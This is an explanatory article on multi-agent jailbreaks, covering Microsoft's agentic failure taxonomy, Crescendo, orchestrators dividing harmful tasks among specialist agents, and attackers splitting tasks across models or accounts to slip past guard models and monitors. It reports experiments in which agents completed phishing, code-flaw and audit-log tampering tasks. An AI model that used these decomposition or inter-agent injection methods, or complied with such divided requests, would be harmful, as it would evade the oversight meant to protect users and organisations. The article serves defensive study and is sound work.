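# Multi-agent jailbreaks in AI systems

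## What a multi-agent jailbreak is

A multi-agent jailbreak gets past an AI system's safety guardrails through exchanges among several agents, and it can work without any agent receiving a request it would refuse. An agent is a language model that pursues a task by taking actions, such as using tools or messaging other agents. A multi-agent system is two or more agents that exchange messages or share memory while they work. A guardrail is any safeguard meant to stop harmful output or action, and a jailbreak is an input that makes a model or system fail to follow its guardrails. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses, named the multi-agent version in April 2025.

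### Where the guardrails sit

A customer-service system might have three agents in a row. The first reads a customer's message and summarises the complaint. The second looks up the order and writes an instruction for handling the complaint. The third has the tools to issue a refund, change an address or send an email.

Two kinds of guardrail protect this chain. Developers train each model to refuse harmful requests, and these trained refusals stay with the model wherever it runs. Filters are separate programs that work only where the builder puts them, often at the two ends of the chain. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the company's kit for building agents runs input filters only for the first agent in a chain and output filters only for the agent that produces the final answer. Builders can also attach filters to particular tools to check what goes into or comes out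 of them.

With only the two end filters, one checks the customer's message and the other checks the final reply. Only the receiving model's own training checks what the first agent writes to the second, or the second to the third.

### Microsoft's definition and its scenario

In their April 2025 whitepaper, *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, Bryan, Severi and colleagues describe an ordinary jailbreak as a specific pattern of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) that makes a system fail to follow its guardrails. They note that the most common defence is to look for known patterns and block them. In a multi-agent system, they write, "a jailbreak could be generated as part of multiple agent interactions". They say this would escape jailbreak detection and result in agent compromise, their term for an agent controlled by an attacker's instructions or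 model.

Their sample scenario fits the customer-service chain easily. An attacker starts with a known jailbreak text, so an input filter would probably catch it. The attacker works out how the agents are arranged and writes a different prompt that gets the next-to-last agent to output the complete jailbreak text. The last agent, which in this chain has the refund and email tools, receives that text as a message from the agent before it and starts following the attacker's instructions.

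A filter on the customer's message misses the attack because the second agent produces the hostile text only after that filter has run. A filter on the final reply may run too late, since the third agent can already have sent the email. The remaining defense is the third model's training, but the hostile text comes from a source whose instructions that model is supposed to follow.

This scenario is difficult for the attacker, who must know the system well enough to predict what the second agent will write. Later testing suggests that learning about the system may be less difficult than it seems. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, which announced the taxonomy's second version in June 2026, describes a year of red-team tests on deployed systems. Many of the most damaging attacks depended on first extracting details of the system's design or capabilities,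 and the testers could often get these just by asking the system.

### The comparison with Crescendo

Bryan and colleagues add that a jailbreak like Crescendo is likely to work this way. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) introduced Crescendo as an attack on a single model over several turns of conversation. (Russinovich also contributed to the taxonomy.) The user starts with a harmless, general question related to the forbidden subject, then repeatedly asks the model to extend or rework what it has just written. The user makes few or no direct references to the goal, and the harmful material builds up in the model's own replies. In manual tests on chat systems of the time, with up to four attempts per task, the model complied in 69 of 70 pairings of system and task, though an output filter then caught the result in two of the 69.

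Researchers still use the attack as a test. In *PsychoPass* (2026), one model writes the escalating messages and another grades the replies, over at most eight turns. An article published by USENIX, a computing association, describes an experiment on why the attack works. The researchers removed the sentence that did most to push the model towards the target, and the success rate stayed high. They attributed the attack's success to the conversation as a whole.

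The whitepaper compares Microsoft's scenario to Crescendo in one sentence, without explaining why. The likely reason is that in both cases a model produces the decisive text, so a filter on user input does not check it. The comparison is otherwise loose. In Microsoft's scenario, a complete, recognisable jailbreak text appears at one point in the chain, where a well-placed filter could catch it. In Crescendo, there may be no such text at any turn, which would leave a filter little to detect.

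Crescendo also needs a memory. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025) points out that models that keep little or no conversation history resist it better. An agent that receives a single message from another agent has no history for the attack to build on, so a Crescendo-like attack on a chain would need agents that share a thread or a memory. Russinovich and colleagues also think the attack works partly because a model gives special weight to text it generated itself, whereas the third agent in a chain is reading text that another agent generated.

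### Three forms, and some neighbours

In common use, "multi-agent jailbreak" also covers a harmful request that someone splits among several agents. Microsoft's narrower definition requires a jailbreak that results in a compromised agent. A split request can succeed without jailbreaking or compromising any agent, since each may simply be doing its job.

Research on multi-agent jailbreaks, in the broad sense of the term, covers three forms. In the first, which Microsoft describes, agents' exchanges produce jailbreak text that nobody typed in. In the second, a task is divided among agents into subtasks that each look harmless but together produce a harmful result. The third is an infectious jailbreak, which spreads from a compromised agent to others without further action by the attacker.

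Several other failures look similar, and a useful test is whether they could happen to one agent alone. Indirect prompt injection could, because it only requires an attacker to hide instructions in a document or email and an agent that cannot tell instructions from data to carry them out. (Microsoft calls this cross-domain prompt injection, or XPIA.) It can still start a multi-agent jailbreak if the planted document causes an agent to write jailbreak text for a neighbouring agent.

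Session context contamination, which Microsoft added in 2026, does not need a second agent either. An adversary introduces data early in a long session that biases the agent's later reasoning without triggering a safety control at any single step. This is close to Crescendo, but applied to an agent's work instead of a conversation. When several agents share one session, it would be hard to tell whether such an attack was context contamination or a multi-agent jailbreak, and the distinction probably matters little.

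Agent impersonation requires several agents, because the others have to mistake the impostor for the real one. In the whitepaper's example, an attacker adds an agent called "security_agent" to a system that already has one with that name, and the workflow goes to the wrong one. The system's routing fails, and the attacker needs no jailbreak text.

The other 2026 addition relevant to the definition is inter-agent trust escalation. A compromised agent claims a false identity, or more permissions than it has, to an orchestrator (the agent that plans a task and hands parts of it to others), and the orchestrator does not check the claim. This too requires more than one agent. The attack starts from an agent that is already compromised, and a multi-agent jailbreak could be how that agent was compromised.

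### How much testing stands behind the entry

Microsoft built the 2025 taxonomy in three steps. Its red team catalogued failures from tests of the company's own agent systems, groups across the company vetted and refined the list, and Microsoft then refined it further through interviews with outside practitioners. In 2026, Microsoft described the first version as largely forward-looking and said it was based partly on threat modelling across the company, which is the systematic search for ways a design could be attacked.

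The whitepaper lists multi-agent jailbreaks among its six "novel" security failures, meaning those that are unique to systems of agents and have not been observed in other generative AI. A failure on this list may not have been observed in agents either. The entry for multi-agent jailbreaks gives a definition, possible effects and a scenario, but no measured results. The whitepaper's only experiment was on a different failure, memory poisoning, and used a planted email to make an assistant forward confidential messages to an outsider. The attack worked in 4 of 10 cases, and in more than 80% once the assistant was instructed to check its memory before replying.

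In *AI Agents Fail in Novel Ways, Put Businesses at Risk*, Pete Bryan, who led the taxonomy, told Lemos (2025) that the more immediate problems were agent compromise, indirect prompt injection, memory poisoning, and attacks that bypass human approval. He did not list multi-agent jailbreaks among them. A multi-agent jailbreak leads to agent compromise, but an attacker can compromise an agent in simpler ways.

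The second version of the taxonomy adds seven failure modes. Microsoft writes that the year of testing confirmed some of the first version's predictions and falsified others, but doesn't specify which. The announcement doesn't name multi-agent jailbreaks among the additions or its examples of what the first version covered. This isn't evidence that Microsoft dropped the entry, since an announcement of additions need not list everything that stays. The most closely related finding concerns session context contamination and step-by-step escalation, which the red team found highly effective and difficult to detect, though Microsoft gives no success rates. Most of the systems couldn't analyse a session as a whole.

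For numbers one has to go to a neighbouring design, multi-agent debate, in which models with assigned roles argue over a question for several rounds and an evaluator writes the final answer. Qi, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Amplified Vulnerabilities*, put harmful questions to four debate frameworks built on GPT-4o, GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and DeepSeek-V3, all of them old models by now. They asked each question plainly, then again inside a rewritten prompt that wrapped it in a story and set the roles pressing one another for detail. GPT-4o graded the harmfulness of the replies from 1 to 5. These are the averages over all four models and both sets of questions:

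| Set-up | Worst message, plain question | Worst message, rewritten | Final answer, plain question | Final answer, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.22 | 2.60 | 1.22 | 2.60 |
| Multi-Persona | 3.43 | 4.57 | 2.20 | 3.73 |
| Exchange of Thoughts | 2.66 | 4.08 | 1.59 | 2.78 |
| ChatEval | 2.44 | 4.39 | 1.61 | 3.05 |
| AgentVerse | 3.40 | 4.35 | 2.62 | 3.45 |

The headline figure in the paper's abstract is an increase in average harmfulness "from 28.14% to 80.34%". These numbers are the smallest and largest of four relative increases in the worst-message score, for AgentVerse and ChatEval, rather than scores before and after.

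Qi and colleagues conclude that debate is inherently more fragile than a single agent. The worst-message scores strongly support this, but they compare the single agent's one reply with the worst of up to nine debate messages, and the worst of nine will tend to score higher even if no single message is more dangerous. Comparing final answers is fairer, and the gap is smaller. With rewritten prompts, Exchange of Thoughts scores barely above the single agent. For GPT-4 on one of the two question sets, three of the four frameworks' final answers scored as less harmful than the single agent's.

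It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from the exchange between agents. In the first round, most debating agents already gave more harmful replies than the single agent, and Qi and colleagues suspect that playing a role weakens a model's refusals. Harmfulness scores then tended to rise from round to round. For GPT-4o in Multi-Persona, with rewritten prompts, the average score of the worst replies rose from about 2.2 to 3.2. But debates could stop early, so the later averages include only the debates that continued, which may have been more harmful from the start.

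The experiment falls short as a test of Microsoft's form in any case, because the harmful question is in the user's prompt from the start, no attacker controls an agent, and the exchange has no filter to evade between the agents. It does give some reason to doubt that agents will reliably correct one another. When any message in a debate reached a score of 3, the final answer also did in 35% to 65% of cases with plain questions, depending on the framework, and in 72% to 88% with rewritten ones.

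### Defences that fit this form

The obvious fix is to screen the messages between agents. In Microsoft's scenario, the second agent sends the third a known jailbreak text in one piece. Running the input filter again at that point would have a good chance of catching it, which suggests that the problem is where the filter was placed more than what filtering can catch.

Screening one message at a time seems much less likely to work against a Crescendo-like version. The best evidence comes from conversations with single models. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* tested a model protected by circuit breakers, a training method that disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content.

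In that 2025 paper, a model acting as judge rated 54.2% of the automated Crescendo attacks as successful despite the defence. Earlier work had found that the same defence held the success rate of a range of single-turn attacks to an average of 3.8%. The two figures come from different tests, so they allow only a rough comparison.

The alternative is stateful monitoring, which judges a message together with earlier or related ones. SC Media reported that Microsoft's 2024 response to Crescendo included a filter that looks at the pattern of a conversation. Microsoft now recommends tracking where each piece of an agent's context came from, watching for unusual build-up, and limiting how much outside content can influence a session. For debates, Qi and colleagues suggest keeping a running harm score across rounds or using a dedicated safety agent, but they tested neither.

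With fixed control flow, ordinary code rather than a model determines which agents and security checks must run and which tools are available in which circumstances. Bryan and colleagues expect this to reduce risk significantly, while giving up some of the autonomy that makes agents useful. In their scenario, the text would still reach the last agent, because it arrives by the proper route, but the code would limit what that agent could do next. If the code allows refunds only on orders with an open complaint, that agent cannot refund anything else, even if it is compromised.

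Verified identity helps least against a multi-agent jailbreak, because the message really does come from the second agent and its credentials are in order. The 2025 whitepaper recommends giving every agent a unique identifier, its own permissions and an audit trail. For high-risk systems, the 2026 update adds cryptographic proof of identity, with a verifiable claim on every message. These measures directly address impersonation and trust escalation. In a multi-agent jailbreak, the audit trail would at least let an investigator find out afterwards which agent produced the text.

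More broadly, Bryan advises in the interview with Lemos setting trust boundaries between the components and not fully trusting the output of generative AI. This is harder to do inside a chain than at its edge. A system can treat a customer's document only as data, but the third agent has to act on the second agent's output for the chain to work. OpenAI advises builders who need a check around every tool call to put it next to the tool that creates the side effect. A check on the refund tool can compare the amount with the order record, regardless of what text led the agent to request the refund. It doesn't catch harmful words in the closing reply, which the output filter still has to handle.

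## When a system's own planner divides a harmful task

A system of agents can carry out a request that its model would refuse on its own, even when no hostile text passes between the agents. The user states a harmful goal openly, and the orchestrator divides it into steps for specialist agents, each of which handles one kind of subtask and often has only some of the tools. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the user asks for an email impersonating a vendor to get sensitive project details from a company manager. GPT-4o refused when working alone. When the same model ran as an orchestrator with four specialists, the system filled in the address, subject and body, and pressed send. No agent refused, and no attacker controlled any of them, so the case falls outside Microsoft's definition.

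### Why safe agents need not form a safe system

The general argument runs as follows:

1. Each agent can judge only what it sees.
2. Harm can lie in a combination of steps that are harmless one by one.
3. Dividing a task can hide the combination from the agents that carry out the steps.
4. A system can therefore do harm even if every agent in it is safe alone.

Most guardrails apply to individual agents. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) calls them "pointwise" because they govern how one instance of a model responds to one input, not how several models behave together.

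*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) gives a short mathematical proof that agents can be safe alone but unsafe together. The proof uses numbered pairs of senders and receivers. Sender 1 only sends the number 1 to receiver 1, which runs a dangerous program if that number arrives and otherwise stops. Each is safe alone, since the sender never runs anything and the receiver never gets a number. Together they are unsafe because the sender supplies the number that makes the receiver run the program.

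Therefore, nobody can write a list of approved agents such that a pair is safe exactly when both agents are on it. Sender 1 is safe with receiver 2, and sender 2 is safe with receiver 1, so all four would have to be on the list. But sender 1 and receiver 1 are unsafe together.

The receiver is a rather artificial agent. It already has the dangerous program, and a tester who sent it enough numbers would find out. Another of Franco and Gershenson's constructions avoids this weakness by using two agents. One runs a program that disguises a number, and the other runs a program that removes the disguise and does the rest of the work. Neither program is the dangerous one, but running them in sequence gives exactly the same result. Even if each agent had its own monitor that recognised the dangerous program perfectly, both monitors would let the work through. A monitor that read both agents' contexts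 could detect the combined program, but if the agents belong to different companies, those companies may not allow such a monitor.

These proofs show that the failure is possible, not that it is common. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 197 works for *SoK* and warn that a failure in a multi-agent system is easily mistaken for one that depends on the agents' interaction. They recommend removing the interaction and checking whether the failure persists, changes in size or disappears. They also note that interaction sometimes makes a system more secure.

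### The same tasks in 13 arrangements

Hagag and colleagues made this kind of comparison by keeping the tasks and scoring fixed and changing only the arrangement of agents. They used three sets of harmful tasks that other researchers had written for single agents: 100 browser tasks such as phishing and fraud, 44 desktop tasks such as forging identity documents, and 160 requests for malicious code. The 13 arrangements were a single agent, six ways of dividing roles under an orchestrator, two layouts without an orchestrator, and four memory settings. They tested all six models on the browser tasks, three on the desktop tasks, and two on the code requests. None of the agents' instructions mentioned safety, so any refusal came from the model's own training.

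Other language models then sorted each run into one of four outcomes: the system refused in planning, refused in execution (after some work had already gone to another agent), carried out part of the harm, or completed the task. The researchers corrected the errors they found in this scoring, then spot-checked a tenth of the remaining logs. They disagreed with 7% of those verdicts, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

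For GPT-4o, these are the percentages of harmful tasks that the system completed:

| Arrangement | Browser | Desktop | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10.0 | 4.5 | 9.4 |
| Orchestrator and one executor | 5.0 | 2.3 | 14.4 |
| Star, two specialists | 38.0 | 4.5 | 25.6 |
| Star, four specialists | 31.0 | 9.1 | 17.5 |
| Chain, four specialists | 16.0 | 15.9 | 42.5 |
| Mesh, four specialists | 7.0 | 13.6 | 20.6 |

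On harmful browser tasks, delegation alone did not make the system less safe. An orchestrator with one executor, an agent that carries out the whole plan, refused 94% of the tasks during planning, compared with 75% for the single agent. With two specialists, planning refusals fell to 40% and completions of harmful tasks nearly quadrupled. The specialist arrangements also did slightly better on ordinary browser tasks (95% to 98%, compared with 93%), so a builder who tested only for usefulness would choose the riskier design.

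This is partly because each specialist starts afresh and sees only the orchestrator's instruction, not the user's request. With two specialists, 60 of the 100 browser tasks got past the orchestrator, and the specialists refused only two of those 60.

It can't explain the larger change, though. The orchestrator reads the user's whole request, as the single agent does, yet it refused far less often. In the phishing example, it wrote the deceptive email itself. Hagag and colleagues say orchestrators divide tasks without evaluating their safety, but this mostly describes the failure rather than explaining it. The role itself may make a model less likely to refuse, as Qi and colleagues suspected of the roles in multi-agent debate. But an orchestrator with one executor has a role too, and on browser tasks it refused more often than the single agent did.

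### Layout and memory

In a star, the specialists communicate only through the orchestrator. Chains and meshes have no orchestrator. In a chain, each agent passes its output to the next in a fixed order. In a mesh, any agent can delegate to any other.

The mesh was safest on browser tasks, completing 7% of the harmful ones against 31% for the star. Hagag and colleagues suggest that each agent in the mesh can see the whole goal and is responsible for all of it, so any of them can recognise the harm and refuse. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't hold for code, where the mesh completed more than twice as many harmful tasks as the single agent. With Llama 70B, the mesh was the worst layout even on browser tasks, at 36%, a point above the star.

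The chain did worst on code, where GPT-4o refused only 8.1% of the tasks during planning. For these tasks, the agents designed, coded, reviewed and tested in that order, as engineers normally do. The researchers think this order made a harmful request look like a legitimate specification to the later agents.

Sharing memory between agents did not reliably reduce completions, which suggests that hidden context is not the whole problem. Hagag and colleagues tested the star and mesh layouts, first letting each agent see its own earlier reasoning and then letting all agents see everyone's actions, observations and reasoning. Completions fell steadily in only one of the six combinations of layout and task, the mesh on code, where they went from 20.6% to 15.0%. In the star, shared memory barely changed browser completions (31% to 33%) and raised code completions from 17.5% to 23.8%.

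One possible reason is that a history of steps, such as a log of clicks and form entries, may not reveal the request behind them. In the default star arrangement, the specialists see the user's words only if the orchestrator copies them out. Shared memory can also help agents coordinate on any task, including harmful ones.

### Where division did less damage

Dividing the work had little effect on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a newer model than GPT-4o. It completed at most 3% of the browser tasks. It completed no code tasks under an orchestrator, however the researchers divided the roles, and two of 160 (1.2%) with the chain. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 1% of browser tasks alone to at most 7%. The weaker models completed many more of the harmful tasks with two specialists. Qwen3-VL rose from 9% to 40% and Llama 70B from 27% to 42%.

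With two specialists, GPT-5.4's orchestrator refused 97% of the browser tasks and 99.4% of the code tasks, which shows that an orchestrator can keep refusing when its job is to divide work. Its specialists therefore almost never had a piece of a harmful task to judge, so these results don't really test Hagag and colleagues' conclusion that models with stronger safety training can detect harm from partial context.

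GPT-5.4's behavior also varied more than its completion rates suggest. When the orchestrator wrote a detailed plan for a single executor, planning refusals on browser tasks fell from 93% to 61%, and the share of tasks partly carried out rose from 3% to 25%. On desktop tasks, the completion rate rose from 11.4% when the model worked alone to 15.9% with one executor, but that is a difference of only two of the 44 tasks.

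Specialists sometimes notice the harm. With three specialists on the code tasks, GPT-4o refused only 13.8% during planning, and the specialists then refused another 38.8%. This is probably because harm in code is often visible in a single subtask. An agent has to know what a malicious function does in order to write it, but it can fill in an email's subject line without knowing what the email is for.

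*Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (Arora, Joel et al., 2025), a Microsoft Research study, compared GPT-4o alone with five multi-agent designs. On AgentHarm, a set of openly harmful tasks, the single agent fully completed 57.3%, while two designs with an orchestrator, Magentic-One and LangGraph, completed 29% and 19%. On harmful web tasks, the single agent completed 46%, Magentic-One 33.6% and LangGraph 16.8%. But when the task was to run harmful code, the rate was higher for Magentic-One (83.7%) than for the single agent (62.5%), and lower for LangGraph (52.8%).

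Arora and colleagues attribute Magentic-One's worse results to the way it gives specialists one action at a time, such as clicking a button, which hides the goal. LangGraph's specialists get larger subtasks, but on the web tasks, specialists in both designs stopped about a third of the runs that got past the orchestrator. Most of the difference came from the orchestrators, which stopped 52% of runs in LangGraph and 3% in Magentic-One. The comparison is slightly unfair to LangGraph's specialists, which probably received only the less obvious tasks, but it suggests that small instructions are not the main reason Magentic-One did worse on the web tasks.

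Hagag and colleagues did not test dedicated monitors or filters, so their figures measure only the protection that a model's training provides in each arrangement. A product with further guardrails could do better.

### When the user's request is harmless

Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, studied a different threat, in which the user asks for something ordinary but harm can come from what the agent finds on the computer or from the result of doing the task. For example, an email may ask the user to install an update using an attached script that is malicious. The researchers wrote 300 such tasks and gave each system three attempts at each. They counted an attack as successful if any attempt did harm.

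Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet failed on 73.0% of the tasks alone and on 92.7% as part of CoAct-1, a system in which an orchestrator hands subtasks to an agent that operates the screen. The 92.7% figure comes from a version with OpenAI's GPT-5 as orchestrator, so the planning model changed as well as the move from one agent to several. With Claude in both roles, the rate was still about 91%. CoAct-1 could also take up to 25 steps on the screen, compared with 15 for Claude alone, which may have helped it finish more tasks, including harmful ones.

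The timing of the refusals suggests that extra steps alone don't explain the results. When Claude worked alone, it nearly always either refused at the first step or didn't refuse at all. In CoAct-1, almost all refusals came from the orchestrator before it had assigned any work, and Claude hardly ever refused as the screen operator.

To find out why, Ding and colleagues picked 43 tasks that Claude alone had refused every time and that CoAct-1 (with GPT-5 as orchestrator) had never refused. For each task, they joined all the orchestrator's subtasks into one text and gave it to Claude alone. They also had the model look at that text and the opening screenshot, work out what the user wanted, and write a new instruction.

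| What Claude received | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| The user's original instruction | 27.9% |
| All the subtasks, rejoined | 79.1% |
| An instruction recovered from the subtasks | 86.1% |

The first figure is above zero because Claude's refusals vary from run to run. The researchers chose tasks on which the two set-ups had differed as much as possible, so the gap would be smaller on an ordinary sample. The gap is still informative because every row involves only one agent, which has all the pieces, so a restricted view can't be the reason it complied. The orchestrator's rewriting had lost something that the model couldn't recover.

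Ding and colleagues think that the subtasks hide the user's intent, which would otherwise alert the agent to a dangerous environment. Another possible reason is that a subtask presents a decision as already made. An agent told to deal with an email can ask whether the attachment is safe, whereas an agent told to run the attachment may assume that someone has checked it. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

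It also can't show what happens when a request is openly harmful. But it is consistent with the disappointing results of shared memory. In both cases, agents could see more of the steps but didn't become reliably safer.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to give every specialist the user's original request along with its subtask. Ding and colleagues' results suggest passing on the exact words, since a reconstruction of the request did no better than the subtasks. A direct test would keep the star arrangement and add only the user's words to each specialist's instruction. None of Hagag and colleagues' 13 arrangements did this. Some builders can't share the request because they separate roles to protect confidential information or comply with regulations.

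Larger subtasks may also make the orchestrator more likely to refuse. Ding and colleagues ran 80 tasks in CoAct-1 with a fixed total of 20 screen steps and varied the number allowed per subtask. The orchestrator refused 5 tasks when each subtask had two steps and 15 when it had to hand over the whole job at once, apparently because it then had to write out a plan in which the risk was visible. The screen operator refused one or two tasks in every version, so most tasks got through even in the best setting.

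A second check at execution can catch harmful tasks that the orchestrator accepted, as it did with the code specialists, but only if a refusal stops the work. Arora and colleagues saw an orchestrator respond to one specialist's refusal by giving the task to another specialist, which completed it. This was rare, and ordinary code could prevent it by ending the task at the first refusal, though this would also stop some legitimate work.

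A separate monitor can also check every step. Ding and colleagues tested MirrorGuard, which checks an agent's screen and reasoning, on 50 especially difficult tasks. It cut the rate of successful attacks from 100% to 24% with one small model and from 96% to 70% with another. With the first model, it also refused 17 of 36 ordinary tasks. These tests used single agents, not multi-agent systems.

Checking only the final answer is much weaker, because the agent may already have acted. In a survey of jailbreak defences, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several on an agent with tools and memory, and checked its plans and memory as well as its answers. An attack that divides the task raised the share of unsafe plans from 26% to 91%, while only 12% of final answers were harmful. A defence called Self-Eval eliminated harmful answers, but 94% of the plans were still unsafe. Under an attack on the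 agent's memory, Self-Eval again stopped every harmful answer, but 96% of the memory content was still unsafe.

Mia and colleagues used small models and one agent, so these numbers are weak evidence of how well the same defences would protect a team. Their literature review is more useful here. Some tools enforce rules on an agent's actions while it runs, but the one they describe in most detail, AgentSpec, checks one step at a time and doesn't predict harm that emerges only over several steps. For communication between agents, they found mostly systems that verify answers or raise alerts, and no general mechanism for enforcing who may delegate what to whom.

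Builders also need to test the same arrangement and model that they deploy. The star was the worst layout for GPT-4o on browser tasks but the best of the three on code and desktop tasks, so a result from one product doesn't reliably predict the result for another. Completion rates alone would not have shown GPT-5.4's rise in partly completed harmful tasks, and tests of ordinary performance would have favoured the specialists.

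## When an attacker divides a task across models and sessions

In the systems that Hagag and colleagues tested, the user stated the harmful goal openly and an orchestrator divided the task. An attacker can also divide the task before sending any of it, give each model one piece, perhaps in a separate session or from a separate account, and then combine the results. The attacker can do this without revealing the goal to the models that do the difficult work.

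### Combining a capable model with a compliant one

In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) describe the attacker's position formally. The attacker has a set of models, M, and each model m turns a prompt x into an output o = m(x). A test r gives r(o) = 1 if o is the harmful output the attacker wants, such as a working malicious program, and r(o) = 0 otherwise. At each turn, the attacker uses all the prompts and outputs so far to choose the next model and prompt. The attacker wins by getting an output with r(o) = 1 within N turns and loses otherwise. Outputs that fail the test can still help the attacker, even if they are harmless in themselves.

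If the attacker has access to only one model, this is ordinary misuse. Access to more models helps only when they have different strengths. Jones and colleagues also have to assume that the attacker is limited in some way, since someone who could write the harmful output unaided could have a model copy it. They mostly study automated attacks, in which a person fixes the strategy in advance.

An attacker can pair a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that complies. Many harmful tasks combine hard but innocent work, which the capable model does, with easy but malicious work, which the weaker model does. The attacker can tell the weaker model everything, with little risk if that model runs on the attacker's own computer.

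In one experiment, the goal was code that does a stated job but contains a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus wrote 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each, which made 300 examples. One of three Claude 3 models wrote an ordinary solution, and a weaker model then added the flaw. For comparison, each model also tried the task alone, both from a single prompt and in the same two steps. GPT-4 judged whether the code worked and contained the flaw. These are the success rates in percent:

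| Weaker model | Alone, one prompt | Alone, two steps | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0 | 3.3 | 42.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3 | 17.0 | 49.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3 | 16.3 | 31.3 |

Claude 3 Opus scored zero alone with either method because it nearly always refused. The paper emphasizes the pairing of Claude 3 Opus with Llama 2 70B, which produced the largest gain. Mistral 7B and Mixtral already succeeded about a quarter of the time from a single prompt, so calling them "safe" is an overstatement. Mixtral did no better with Claude 3 Haiku, the least capable of the three Claude models, than it did alone.

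These models are now old. The problems were synthetic, and Jones and colleagues admit that some of their team struggled to judge the code without a model's help. They argue that a jump from 3% to 43% is too large for these weaknesses to explain. That seems right for Llama 2 70B, but the weaknesses could more plausibly explain Mixtral's gain of six points.

They also expected division to keep working even if jailbreaks became difficult or impossible. Later results mostly support this. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) assembled 50 multiple-choice biology questions that safety-trained models refused and weak models usually got wrong. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, divided each question, sent the pieces to a stronger model and used the replies to choose an answer. With GPT-5 as the stronger model, it answered 45.3% of the questions correctly,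 or 50.6% after being trained to divide them better. The best of four jailbreaks reached 18.7%. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was much easier to jailbreak, the best jailbreak reached 88.7% and division at most 82.0%.

The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of dividing a task, because the small model can guess at a multiple-choice question while a refusal scores nothing. GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the pieces, so many of them can't have looked entirely innocent. The gain doesn't seem to come from better reasoning, because dividing a question lowered accuracy when a model would answer it directly.

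### Whether to call it a jailbreak

Jones and colleagues call the risk "fundamentally different from jailbreaking" because the attacker circumvents no safety mechanism. In their experiment, the attacker asked Claude for ordinary code, and Claude wrote it, as its developers intended. A model that nobody could jailbreak would have written it too. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) makes the same distinction, because an attack can succeed even if no single answer is prohibited.

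Dividing a task can arguably be called a jailbreak because it can defeat safeguards in the system around the model. A provider may have a monitor that reads all of a customer's requests together. If the customer spreads a task over several accounts to escape that monitor, they have defeated a guardrail, even though each model behaved properly.

The objection is also weaker when the pieces of the task are actions. An agent that falsifies a financial record in six harmless-looking steps has done something it would have refused to do if asked directly, whereas Claude never added a flaw to anything.

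The choice between "jailbreak" and "misuse" matters mainly because the word suggests a remedy. Developers can respond to a jailbreak by training the model to refuse more reliably, but a model that refused to write ordinary code would be useless to programmers, so "misuse" is the better word for the code experiment. "Jailbreak" is more reasonable when an agent carries out, piece by piece, a task that its guardrails would have stopped as a whole.

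### Current agents on whole and divided tasks

Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tested this kind of attack with DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks such as tampering with audit logs or invoices. The agents worked in a simulated company with databases, code repositories, file storage and chat. GPT-4o divided each task into three to nine subtasks, six on average. Each agent received the subtasks in order, and the researchers cleared its conversation history between subtasks to imitate an attacker who uses a different account for each step. Only the changes the agent had made to the company's systems carried over.

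Three guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe, judged each subtask in isolation. On average, they rated 96.5% to 97.3% of the 1,522 subtasks as benign. These figures slightly overstate the guards' weakness, because an attack can fail if a filter blocks even one necessary step. The guards would interrupt at most about a fifth of the tasks, and only if every flagged subtask belonged to a different task. An attacker could then rephrase the blocked step and try again.

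The table gives percentages of all 253 tasks. Kothamasu and colleagues counted a divided task as refused if the agent refused any part of it, and as completed only if every check on the outcome passed.

| Agent's model | Refused, whole | Refused, divided | Completed, whole | Completed, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 93.7 | 16.6 | 0.0 | 48.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4 | 14.6 | 0.0 | 42.7 |
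| GPT-5 | 92.9 | 9.1 | 0.0 | 64.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 53.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 68.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4 | 6.2 | 0.0 | 68.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8 | 1.8 | 15.7 | 32.0 |

GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer divided tasks than their smaller relatives, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. After reading the logs, Kothamasu and colleagues blamed overthinking. The larger models also refused more often, but refusals account for only about 8 to 11 points of the 20-to-25-point gap. The researchers tested each larger model only once, so small differences between those two models mean little.

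Dividing a task also makes it easier to carry out, which complicates the results. Qwen3-Coder-30B shows this best because it refused relatively few whole tasks. Among the tasks it didn't refuse, its completion rate rose from about 21% when they were whole to 33% when they were divided. The other models refused too many whole tasks for a useful comparison.

The researchers gave the whole tasks to a small Llama model with its refusals removed, and it completed none of them. They didn't give it the divided versions, and doing so would be a useful further control. If it could complete many of those, attackers would have less need for a safety-trained model.

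DecompBench's tasks were also written to be divisible, so the results probably overstate the effect of dividing harmful tasks in general. The effect was substantial but much smaller on MT-AgentRisk, a benchmark that adapts tasks from earlier collections. When those tasks were spread over several turns, GPT-5-mini's completion rate rose from 32.6% to 48.5% and its refusal rate fell from 46.0% to 24.4%.

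The model that divided the tasks, GPT-4o, did receive every harmful goal. An attacker needs a model that will do this planning or has to do it personally.

### Evidence from real attacks

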